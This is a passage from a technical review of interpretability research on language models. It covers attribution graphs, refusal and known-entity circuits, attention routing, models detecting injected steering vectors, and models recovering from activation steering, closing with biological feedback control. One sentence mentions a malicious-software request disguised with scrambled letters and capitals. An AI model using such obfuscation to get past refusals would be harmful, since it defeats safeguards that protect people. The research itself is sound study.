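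This explains why the model answered at all, and it explains this one error well. To show that familiar names often cause hallucinations, researchers would have to test the model on many people and measure separately how familiar each name is to the model and whether it knows the fact being asked about.

The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so, like Frank's directional interventions, they show little about how much the features normally contribute. In the Batson case, the effect grew steadily as the researchers increased the activation, which is better evidence than an effect at a single extreme setting. Lindsey and colleagues take the need for large interventions, and their failure to cause a refusal in the Jordan prompt, as signs that they have found only part of the mechanism.

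Lindsey and colleagues report that a 2024 study of Google's Gemma models, by Javier Ferrando and other researchers, also found features for known and unknown entities, and showed that they causally affect a model's assessment of whether it can answer a question about an entity. That study extracted features with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Because it used a different model and a different extraction method from the Haiku study, the distinction between known and unknown entities is unlikely to be specific to Haiku or to cross-layer transcoders. The Haiku study adds the default refusal and the features that inhibit it, and the evidence for this mechanism comes from Haiku.

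### Testing a graph in the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so every claim about the original model needs a separate test. To run this test, Ameisen and colleagues choose a group of features and a range of layers. They change the features' activations, often to a negative multiple of the normal value, and add the resulting change to the original model's MLP outputs in that range. They hold those outputs fixed and let the later layers respond, while keeping attention patterns at their normal values.

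Part of the result is guaranteed in advance. If the graph has arrows from A to B and from B to C, and B is within the range of layers that the researchers have fixed, inhibiting A must change B exactly as the graph predicts, because both calculations use the same vectors and the same frozen attention. The informative results are the effects on C and the final output. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the output as the most important check. In the Batkin experiment, the method may partly guarantee a drop in the "can't answer" features, but it does not guarantee the change from an apology to the name of a sport. The researchers also finalised their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

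In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and measured how downstream features changed. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. This is fairly high, though some of the agreement may again come from direct effects that the set-up nearly guarantees. In another broad test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the response. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they are better at reconstructing activations.

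An attribution graph is therefore more reliable about the direction of a nearby effect than about the strength of a distant one. This matters especially for studying amplification. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into layer 1 features that write to many later layers, which makes the graph easier to read but hides repeated strengthening. In the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the simpler graph shows the wrong mechanism.

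Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published cases are from that quarter, and even there the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. In one case where the method failed, a user had disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

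### What fixed attention leaves out

For a study of routing, the most serious gap is that the attribution graph shows what an attention head moved from one token to another, but not why it attended there. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which is accurate but unhelpful because it doesn't explain how the model found the right word to copy. Elhage and colleagues had explained that step in a toy model four years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a regression on this point.

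The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. When Haiku picks option B, "1945", as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the question but doesn't show how the model selected B rather than A or C.

The known-entity circuit also depends on this step, though less. Some heads must carry information about the name to the position where the model starts its answer. If they attend differently to familiar and unfamiliar names, that difference is part of the mechanism, but a graph with fixed attention does not explain it.

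### Why a head attends where it does

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Let $f_i$ be the features at the position that attends, with activations $a_i$, and $g_j$ the features at the position it may attend to, with activations $b_j$. Leaving out the constant that scales every score,

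$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(f_i W_{QK}\, g_j^{\top}\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

A large positive term means that this pair of features increases attention to the position, and a negative term means that it reduces attention.

The researchers also needed to know which heads are responsible for an edge. Information can pass between features many layers apart through a huge number of sequences of heads. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and can pass through at most one head at a time. This let them divide the part of an edge that goes through attention into one contribution per head. However, the steps through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt in question.

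In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copy "Sally" matched features for both names in general and names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from those the heads could match, the model stopped copying and predicted common aunt names instead. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", two pairs of features contributed to the same attention score. A "Mary" feature matched a "token after *Mary*" feature, as in a textbook induction head, and "name of aunt/uncle" features matched each other.

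The intervention required changing about 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that the other heads compensate when they aren't frozen, as in the Hydra effect.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the option "1945". They generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a choice. Moving the "correct answer" feature from option B to option A or C changed the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues could not work out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs.

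The clearest case of routing came from the question "The color of a banana is yellow?", to which Haiku answers "Yes". It answers "No" if the colour is red. The older kind of graph could not explain the difference, because the relevant edges start from similar features on "banana" in both cases. The two cases differed in which heads carried the information. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and turn what they read into a signal that the statement is plausible. "Discordance heads" attend there when the two don't match, and turn what they read into a signal that something is wrong.

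The researchers tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one only in the input that these heads use to decide where to attend. Attention moved from the first set of heads to the second, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could reverse the answer. The same heads seemed to distinguish true from false sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, without a clear sign that the model first worked out the total.

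How much a head attends to a word also depends on the other words' scores, because positions compete in the softmax. A head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored badly. The method lists negative pairs at every position, but a person has to look through them to find the ones that matter. It also leaves out some effects of word order, which in many models don't pass through the residual stream. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space where queries and keys interact into a small number of interpretable parts. A head's score is high when the query and the key align within one of these parts.

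### Larger tests in Gemma

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Claude because its weights are private, but Anthropic has released an open-source version of its tools. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs these tools produce, researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have worked on replications and extensions.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B with 44,596 interventions. They started from one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A program grouped the features in each graph by how they responded to a few related prompts. The researchers then suppressed the features for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether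 the model named the second state's capital. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let attention patterns change in response to these interventions.

They compared the labelled features with randomly chosen ones, matched for number and layer:

| Question | Pairs tested | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
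| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

They also tried the features with the highest influence scores in the graph, ignoring their labels and matching their total influence to that of the labelled groups. This redirected only 4.2% of the state capitals, so what a feature represents matters a great deal, and high influence alone is a poor guide to what changing it will do. Hand-labelled groups from the Dallas graph did about as well as the automatic ones, with 38 successes out of 49 compared with 40.

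The success rates overstate what one planned intervention would achieve. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo counted the best result from seven combinations of features, and searched for a better strength when the default multiplier of 20 failed. The comparison with random features is still fair, because those had the same advantage. Some combinations also include features that promote the answer directly. Amplifying a "say Austin" feature can produce "Austin" whether or not the model normally reaches that answer through Texas. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the labels identify features with specific effects, but it gives weaker support to the arrows between those features.

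Labels need this kind of check. Birardi and Paulo cite a 2025 study by Heap and others, which found that automatic interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders can be similar whether the model is trained or has random weights. A feature can therefore look meaningful in a list of examples even when the network has learned nothing. A comparable experiment on the known-entity circuit would activate the same features across hundreds of familiar and unfamiliar names and let attention change in response. As a control, it would activate random features at equal strength.

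## How models detect and correct a disturbance in their own activations

In the known-entity circuit, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and features for something familiar switch that default off. A circuit with a similar layout affects whether a model reports that someone has tampered with its activations. Jack Lindsey tested such reports in a 2025 paper by adding a vector for a concept such as "bread" (a *steering vector*) to the residual stream while the model ran, then asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

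Lindsey did not investigate the mechanism, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced it in open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B.

### Injecting a concept

To make the vector $v_c$ for a concept $c$, they gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", took the residual stream at the last token in layer 37 of 62, and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. During the test they added the result to the stream at the same layer,

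$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_c,$$

usually with a strength $\alpha$ of 4. The prompt told the model that the researchers would inject a thought on half of the trials. A second language model judged whether each reply claimed a detection and whether it named the right concept.

Adding a "bread" vector to a model's activations makes the word "bread" more likely, which easily explains how the model can name the concept. It is harder to explain how the model detects that the vector was added, because the vector doesn't encode that fact.

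Across 500 concepts, Gemma claimed a detection on 38% of injected trials and on none of the control trials. It reported 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never reported 63 others. It always detected "garlic" and never detected "silk" or "irony". In one "irony" trial it denied noticing anything while comparing itself to a character in a philosophical joke, so a vector can affect a reply without leading to a report. The model gave no false alarms on trials numbered 1 to 10, but writing "Trial 30" in the prompt reliably made it report a thought about apples.

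Models seem to acquire this ability in post-training. The base version of Gemma claimed a detection on about 42% of control trials and about the same share of injected ones. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released snapshots from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues reproduced this with 5,000 pairs, after which the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. When they randomly shuffled which answer in each pair counted as better, the difference was 0.6 points. They don't know why learning to prefer better answers on topics such as maths or coding has this effect.

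### Evidence carriers and gates

To find the parts responsible for detection, the researchers replaced the output of each MLP block after the injection with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing block 45's output reduced detection the most, from 39% to 24%. Block 45 was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when the researchers copied it from an injected run into an ordinary one. Ablating any whole attention layer had hardly any effect.

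They then broke the MLP blocks into features with transcoders, as in the Haiku study, except that each transcoder covered a single layer. They ranked the features by how much each raised the logit for "No" relative to "Yes", and took the top 200 as candidate *gates*. The strongest gate, in layer 45, normally responds to text just before an emphatic "no".

This gate is most active when there is no injection. It becomes less active as the injected vector gets larger, whether the experimenter adds or subtracts the vector, so a plot of its activation against injection strength forms an upside-down V. The correlation between its activation and the size of the injection is −0.85.

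One feature cannot easily produce this curve, because it applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so along any one direction its activation can only rise or only fall. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for features in between, and found them mostly in the layers just after the injection. These *evidence carriers* rise steadily as the stream moves in a particular direction, and their output suppresses the gates. A toy version needs one carrier for each sign of $\alpha$:

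$$c_+ = \max(0, \alpha), \qquad c_- = \max(0, -\alpha), \qquad \text{gate} = \max(0,\ 5 - c_+ - c_-).$$

The gate is at 5 without an injection and at 1 when $\alpha$ is 4 or −4. With enough carriers for different directions, the gate would drop when almost any concept is injected. Some real carriers are specific, such as features for geological terms that respond to "granite", while others respond to interjections and changes of topic.

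To test the link, the researchers reset the carriers to their no-injection values while the injection continued. Across six concepts, the top gate's activation roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting control features had almost no effect. Normalisation could also contribute to the upside-down V, since a large added vector shrinks a feature's other inputs whichever way the vector points. But normalisation would not explain why resetting the carriers has such a large effect.

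The researchers also measured the effect of each group of features on the model's answers:

| Features | Detection after resetting them to no-injection values | Detection after copying them into runs without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200 gates | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | At most 25.1% |
| 441,000 evidence carriers | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | About 10.5% |
| The 200 features that most favour "Yes" | Hardly changes | Near zero |

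Resetting a gate restores its push towards "No". This makes the first row less surprising, because the researchers chose these features for pushing towards "No". The last row is more informative. The features that push towards "Yes" don't matter, so the injection seems to work mainly by removing a push towards "No" rather than by adding one towards "Yes".

"Gate" has a looser meaning here than it did earlier. The refusal gate in Qwen3-8B adds almost nothing to the logits of refusal words, whereas these features directly lower the logit of "Yes", and earlier features can switch them off. No single one of them determines the answer. The top gate's activation correlates only weakly with how often the model detects a concept (−0.23), and it falls somewhat even for "monuments", which the model never reported.

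Gemma can also detect more than it normally reports. At a strength of 2, removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The gate kept its upside-down V in this altered model, so the gate isn't just part of the refusal mechanism. Separately, the researchers trained one vector and added it permanently to an MLP block. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on 100 concepts outside the training set, without false alarms.

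The V is much weaker in the base model. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training builds the gates. But they used a transcoder trained on the chat model for both models, so some of the difference may come from its poorer fit to the base model.

### Detecting where the disturbance is

Macar and colleagues left the role of attention unclear. Six months later, *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) described a circuit made entirely of attention heads. Each prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of the words, or nowhere, and the model has to answer with that word's label, or with "none" if they injected nothing. They score only the first token of the answer, so they need no judge, and the model can't infer a disturbance from odd text it has already written.

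Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B were tested with six ways of labelling the words. In trials with an injection, the models named the right one of ten positions 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In trials without one, they correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time, so Llama's false-alarm rate was over a third.

Two groups of heads affect these answers. The *gate heads* are 32 heads in the middle layers, selected by a trained mask, that together do most to change whether the model names a position at all. The *router heads*, one or two per model in a later layer, help select which position it names. When an injection occurs, these heads attend more to the token just after the disturbed word. When Zou and colleagues forced them to attend to the token after a different word, two of the models named that word in 63% and 70% of trials. Gemma named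 it in 36% and still named the original word in 28%.

### Crossing the gates and the routers

These experiments don't show whether the two groups have different functions, since both might carry the same information about a disturbance at a certain word. Zou and colleagues therefore gave them conflicting information. In a run without an injection, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at, say, word 3, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at word 7.

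The models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3% to 5%. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the remaining answers were "none". When a model named a position, it was the router's about three quarters of the time in Qwen and about half the time in Llama. Most of the other positions Llama named were words that neither source run had disturbed.

A second version of the experiment tests whether information about the location is enough to produce a report. The researchers again started without an injection and combined outputs from ordinary and injected runs. The last three columns give the share of trials in which each model named any position:

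| Gate heads from | Router heads from | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Ordinary run | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Ordinary run | Injected run | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Injected run | Ordinary run | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Injected run | Injected run | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Router outputs alone barely change the rate, while gate outputs raise it by about 26 to 31 points. In the reverse experiment, on a run with an injection, restoring the gate heads to their ordinary values makes "none" the most common answer, even when the router heads still carry a location.

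It is less certain whether this is gating in the strict sense. These tests fix the router heads' outputs, so the gate heads cannot be switching the router heads on or off. They might control how later components use the router heads' signal, or they might only add their own push against "none". In the second case, the signal should raise the rate by about the same amount whether the gate heads are on or off. It does in Llama, adding 6.0 points with them on and 5.5 with them off. The corresponding changes are 14.1 and 3.5 points in Qwen, and a 19.0-point rise and a slight fall in Gemma. Qwen and Gemma therefore show an interaction, but two signals that simply add in the logits could also produce one in the final answers, because only the highest-scoring answer counts.

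### Whether the two accounts agree

In both studies, reporting a disturbance is partly separate from identifying or locating it. In Gemma 3 27B, resetting the gate features removed about three quarters of detections. But when the researchers started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, it still named the concept in 46% of trials, compared with 58% before the reset.

The gates in the two studies work differently. Those described by Macar and colleagues are active when there is no disturbance, and they suppress a report. The gate heads described by Zou and colleagues promote a report when they carry values from an injected run, and in this respect they are more like evidence carriers.

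The findings on attention come from different tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Macar and colleagues keep injecting the vector while the model writes its answer, so an MLP block can detect the disturbance at the tokens where the model has to respond. In the ten-word task, the disturbance is at an earlier token, and only attention heads can carry information from there to the answer. Macar and colleagues also ablated one attention layer at a time, which could easily miss a group of heads spread over several layers. Zou and colleagues searched only for heads and say that the role of MLP blocks has yet to be studied.

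Zou and colleagues also object that transcoders only approximate the model's own computation. Their method avoids this problem, but its weakness is that it trains a mask to change the answer, so it will find heads that do so. They compared these heads with random sets of 32 heads from the same layers, which had smaller effects. Using both methods on one model and one task could show whether the gate heads feed the gate features.

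The head-level study also helps explain why models report some concepts more reliably than others. How well a disturbance matches the gate heads' queries seems to matter more than its size. For the concepts that models located best, the largest change in the heads' keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as big as for concepts they located poorly, but the queries picked up that change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly.

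### The objection that this is anomaly detection

According to Zou and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argues that such results are consistent with generic anomaly detection, in which the model reacts to something odd in its activations without a separate process that represents its own state. Others have suggested that steering simply makes models more likely to say "yes". Macar and colleagues cite an experiment on a Mistral model in which steering raised "Yes" by a similar amount for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

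A bias toward answering "yes" can't explain how a model picks the right word out of ten. Macar and colleagues also took pairs of concepts that the model often detects and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, at most one of each pair of opposite vectors should trigger it, but both did in 23% of pairs.

Zou and colleagues answer the objection that the model is merely detecting anomalies partly by defining introspection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report is accurate, depends on the internal state, does not rely on text the model has already written, and is not a direct translation of the disturbance into an answer. Their evidence that the last condition is met is that location information from the router heads is not enough to produce a report.

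As a control, the researchers also injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. The models named the right position in only 0.8%, 6.7% and 0.0% of trials, and named any position no more often than when nothing was injected, so a large disturbance alone isn't enough to make them report one. When the researchers instead replaced a word in the list with the name of the concept and injected nothing, the models located it at most 11% of the time, so a word that looks out of place isn't enough either.

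The comparison with random vectors is uneven because Zou and colleagues chose the 300 concepts that the models located best from a whole vocabulary, but did not select the random vectors. Also, a detector that responds only to meaningful concepts in the wrong place is still an anomaly detector, though a selective one. Zou and colleagues accept this, and regard anomaly detection as a possible first stage of introspection. The experiments are good evidence that an internal change can cause a report without any cue from the text, but they don't settle whether the model represents its own state in the stronger sense that the critics ask for.

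### Restarting in the middle of an answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can recover from a disturbance rather than only report it. They asked models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while amplifying an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature on every generated token, whatever the model wrote.

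In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while its activations were pushed towards "body positions". Its answer began with standing, sitting and lying down, then the model wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light refracts.

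Recoveries like this are rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and the last attempt was better than the first in 3.8%, so about half of the restarts helped. Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters restarted successfully in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. McKenzie and colleagues cannot tell whether Llama-3.3-70B recovers more often because of its size, architecture or training. They counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude answers in which a model drifts back to the topic without comment.

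The rate also depends on the set-up. The researchers tuned the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average, since weaker steering has little effect and stronger steering produces gibberish. They steered the 70-billion-parameter model at layer 33 because the behaviour was clearer there. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect is not specific to sparse autoencoders. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised restarts to 31.7% and successful restarts to 14.8%.

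Training Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. The researchers did not steer the model during this training, and doing so might have produced a different result.

### Features associated with self-correction

To look for the mechanism, McKenzie and colleagues selected 26 features whose activation differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. In 146 answers with a successful restart, these features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in 50 answers that were right from the start. After the correction, they were still 2.1 times as active.

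The increase is consistent with the idea that the features help detect when an answer has gone off topic. But the comparison group contained only answers that had stayed on topic. It included no off-topic answers that the model never corrected, so the increase could indicate an upcoming correction or just off-topic text.

Ablating all 26 features, by setting them to zero, reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity had no such effect. The features therefore contribute causally to restarts, but about three quarters of restarts happen without them.

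Only about half of the 26 features were clearly more active on mismatched answers, so the set doesn't consist only of off-topic detectors. On 20 new questions, ablating only the features that were more active on mismatched answers reduced the rate of successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.3%, and ablating only the others reduced it to 2.9%. Ablating all 26 had a smaller effect, reducing it to 3.8%. Each condition had about 240 answers, so these differences amount to only a few answers and are weak evidence for ranking the three ablations.

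### A loop through the written text

Within one forward pass, layer 33 cannot respond to the last layer's output, but on later passes it can respond to the text the model has written. The steered activations make an off-topic token more likely, and once the model has written that token, every layer can respond to it on the next pass. If the new context makes a restart likely, the model may write one, which then becomes context too.

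Attention heads can also read activations at earlier positions directly. But a head in layer 50 can read only what the layers below it wrote there, so attention can't carry information back to an earlier layer. Information from the last layer can reach the first only through the generated token.

Let $b$ be the push and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the text so far, including the question. The model chooses the next token from

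$$p_b(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

The steering push is constant, so only the text can change the probabilities from one token to the next. Any recovery during an answer must therefore depend on what the model has already written. It could also depend on the push, if the model responds differently to the same text with the push than without it.

McKenzie and colleagues tested several links of this loop by intervention. For the link from activations to text, they switched the push on and off. Llama-3.3-70B's first attempts averaged about 26 with the push on, while every model averaged at least 88 without it.

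To test whether off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, researchers copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers into a model without steering and let it continue. The model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections improved the answer. With steering on, it corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those corrections improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even with no disturbance in the activations to detect. If anything, steering hinders correction. This test is the reverse of the ten-word task, where the activations changed but the text did not.

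On-topic text helps a steered model stay on topic. The researchers started an answer with on-topic text, then turned on the steering and scored only the continuation. The continuations averaged 30.4, compared with 8.7 for steered answers without such a start. Text that the model wrote after its own corrections scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement after a correction, and that the rest might come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms.

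That inference is weaker than it looks, because some of the gap may come from how the answers were selected. The 54.5 comes from 447 answers that the researchers selected because the correction succeeded, while the continuations in the other condition were new and could turn out well or badly. A fairer test would cut off each answer just after the correction and generate several new continuations from that point.

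The links through the 26 features are only partly tested. Ablation shows that the features affect restarts, but the evidence that off-topic text activates them and corrected text reduces their activation comes from measurements during ordinary runs. One could test this by leaving the push on, replacing the off-topic text with on-topic text just before a restart, and checking whether the features' activations fall and the restart disappears.

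The loop is also a weak correction mechanism. Integral feedback in biology, which the next section explains, can completely cancel the effect of a constant disturbance on the output. In contrast, the model doesn't restart most of its answers, about half of its restarts don't improve the answer, and even a good second attempt can contain traces of the disturbance.

### Showing a model its own activations

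In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a feedback loop through text. In each turn, they calculated a score from a model's activations on a sentence and showed it to the model in the next message. They told the model to raise or lower the score. In control sessions they showed random scores instead, which breaks the link from activations back to text and leaves everything else the same.

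When the models could write their own sentences, two of five moved their scores considerably. Relative to the control sessions, Gemma-4-31B had moved its score 24 points in the requested direction by turn 20, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its score 11. A hundred points cover nearly the whole range of a reference set of sentences. But other models moved the scores by similar amounts when they wrote the sentences instead. The writer can apparently learn from the feedback which sentences score well, without access to the activations behind the score.

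Baldelli and colleagues then inserted the same sentence as the model's reply in every turn, so the score could change only if the model processed the sentence differently. Seven of ten models showed no control over the score. In the other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the score differed by at most about 2 points between instructions to raise it and instructions to lower it. Text feedback can therefore change how these three models process an identical sentence, but the effect is about a tenth as large as when they choose their own words.

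## Biological models of feedback and regulation, and what network models lack beside them

Language models seldom recover from a constant push on their activations, and when they do, they often recover only partly. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* recovers almost perfectly from a comparable disturbance. When the concentration of a chemical around it changes and stays changed, its behaviour shifts for a while and then returns to what it was before. Biologists can explain this recovery in a few equations, which are a useful standard for the circuits in the previous sections.

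### How a bacterium resets its sensor

*E. coli* swims in smooth runs interrupted by tumbles, each of which points it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant is rising, so it drifts towards the source, a behaviour called chemotaxis. In uniform surroundings, the tumbling rate settles at the same value whether the concentration is high or low. Biologists call this return to baseline *adaptation*, and it keeps the bacterium sensitive to small changes over a wide range of concentrations.

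Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, modelled the pathway in four steps:

1. Receptors are either active or inactive. Active ones add phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then binds to the bacterium's motors and causes tumbling.
2. An attractant that binds to a receptor makes it less likely to be active, so tumbling quickly becomes rarer.
3. An enzyme called CheR slowly attaches methyl groups to receptors, which makes them more likely to be active.
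4. Another enzyme, CheB, removes methyl groups, but only from active receptors.

The last step creates a feedback loop. When an attractant reduces activity, CheB can act on fewer receptors while CheR continues as before, so methyl groups build up until activity recovers.

In the simplest version, $A$ is the amount of active receptor and $E_m$ the amount of methylated receptor:

$$\frac{dE_m}{dt} = V_R - V_B\,\frac{A}{K + A}.$$

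CheR works at its full rate $V_R$ all the time. CheB has a maximum rate $V_B$, and reaches half of it when $A = K$. Methylation stops changing when the two rates are equal, which happens at

$$A_{\text{steady}} = K\,\frac{V_R}{V_B - V_R}.$$

The concentration of the attractant does not appear in this formula. With $K = 1$, $V_R = 1$ and $V_B = 3$, the steady activity is 0.5. If an attractant lowers activity to 0.2, CheB removes methyl groups at a rate of $3 \times 0.2/1.2 = 0.5$, half the rate at which CheR adds them, so methylation and activity rise together until activity is back at 0.5. Recovery requires $V_B$ to be larger than $V_R$, and it fails if CheR runs out of receptors to modify before activity returns to 0.5.

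### Exact adaptation without exact parameters

Earlier models of chemotaxis also produced adaptation, but only if the rates had precisely the right values. Barkai and Leibler's full model has nine rate constants and three protein concentrations, and they changed all of these at random by a factor of two. Over 80% of the altered versions stayed within 15% of perfect adaptation. Most of the rate constants could vary individually by several orders of magnitude without much effect.

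The time the model takes to adapt and its steady level of activity were much more sensitive, and both varied widely. In the example above, raising $V_R$ from 1 to 1.5 moves the steady activity from 0.5 to 1, but the bacterium still returns to its new level after any change in the attractant. This fits an older observation that genetically identical bacteria differ in how often they tumble and how fast they adapt, yet all of them adapt. The model also predicts that these two differences are correlated, as experiments had found.

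In 1999, Alon, Surette and colleagues tested the idea in living bacteria by systematically changing the amounts of proteins in the pathway. Steady-state behaviour and adaptation time varied strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not. Knocking out a protein may show that adaptation needs it, but could not show that adaptation stays exact over a range of protein amounts.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback, which engineers use to hold a machine's output at a target despite disturbances. They also argue that any system whose adaptation is both perfect and robust must contain integral feedback in some form.

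### Integral feedback and feedforward cancellation

Two lines are enough for a working example. Let $u$ be an outside signal, $y$ the output, and $x$ a correction that accumulates over time:

$$y = u - x, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = k\,(y - 1).$$

Suppose that $u$ has been 2 for a long time, so that $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. If $u$ then jumps to 5, the output $y$ jumps to 4, since $x$ has not had time to change. Because $y$ is now above 1, $x$ grows until $y$ is exactly 1 again. During the return, $y = 1 + 3e^{-kt}$. A larger $k$ makes the return faster, but $y$ returns to 1 for any positive $k$. The correction $x$ is $k$ times the total of all past errors, which is why engineers call it integral feedback.

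Feedforward regulation can also cancel a signal. In $y = u - bu + 1$, a second path from $u$ subtracts $b$ times the signal. If $b$ is exactly 1, the output is always 1, with no delay. If $b$ is 0.9, the output is 1.2 when $u$ is 2 and 1.5 when $u$ is 5, and the error persists because nothing in the system measures $y$.

| Situation | Integral feedback | Feedforward, b = 1 | Feedforward, b = 0.9 |
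|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ is 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| $u$ jumps to 5 | 4, then back to 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| $u$ is 2, and something else adds 1 to $y$ | 2, then back to 1 | 2 | 2.2 |

The last row shows a bigger difference than the tuning of $b$. Even a perfectly tuned feedforward path corrects only for the signal it receives, whereas integral feedback corrects for any constant disturbance to the output, including those the system has no sensor for.

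Integral feedback has limits too. It corrects an error only after the error occurs, and the molecule that carries the correction must not be lost in proportion to its amount. According to *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations*, cells usually achieve this by removing that molecule at a constant rate, however much of it there is. If the cell in the example also lost some of $x$ in proportion to its amount, at a rate of $0.1k$, $y$ would settle at about 1.09 when $u$ is 2 and at 1.36 when $u$ is 5. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in nature and near-perfect adaptation may be enough for a living cell.

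Feedforward cancellation doesn't always need careful tuning, because a system can divide by the signal instead of subtracting it. Suppose that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u - x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = u - xy.$$

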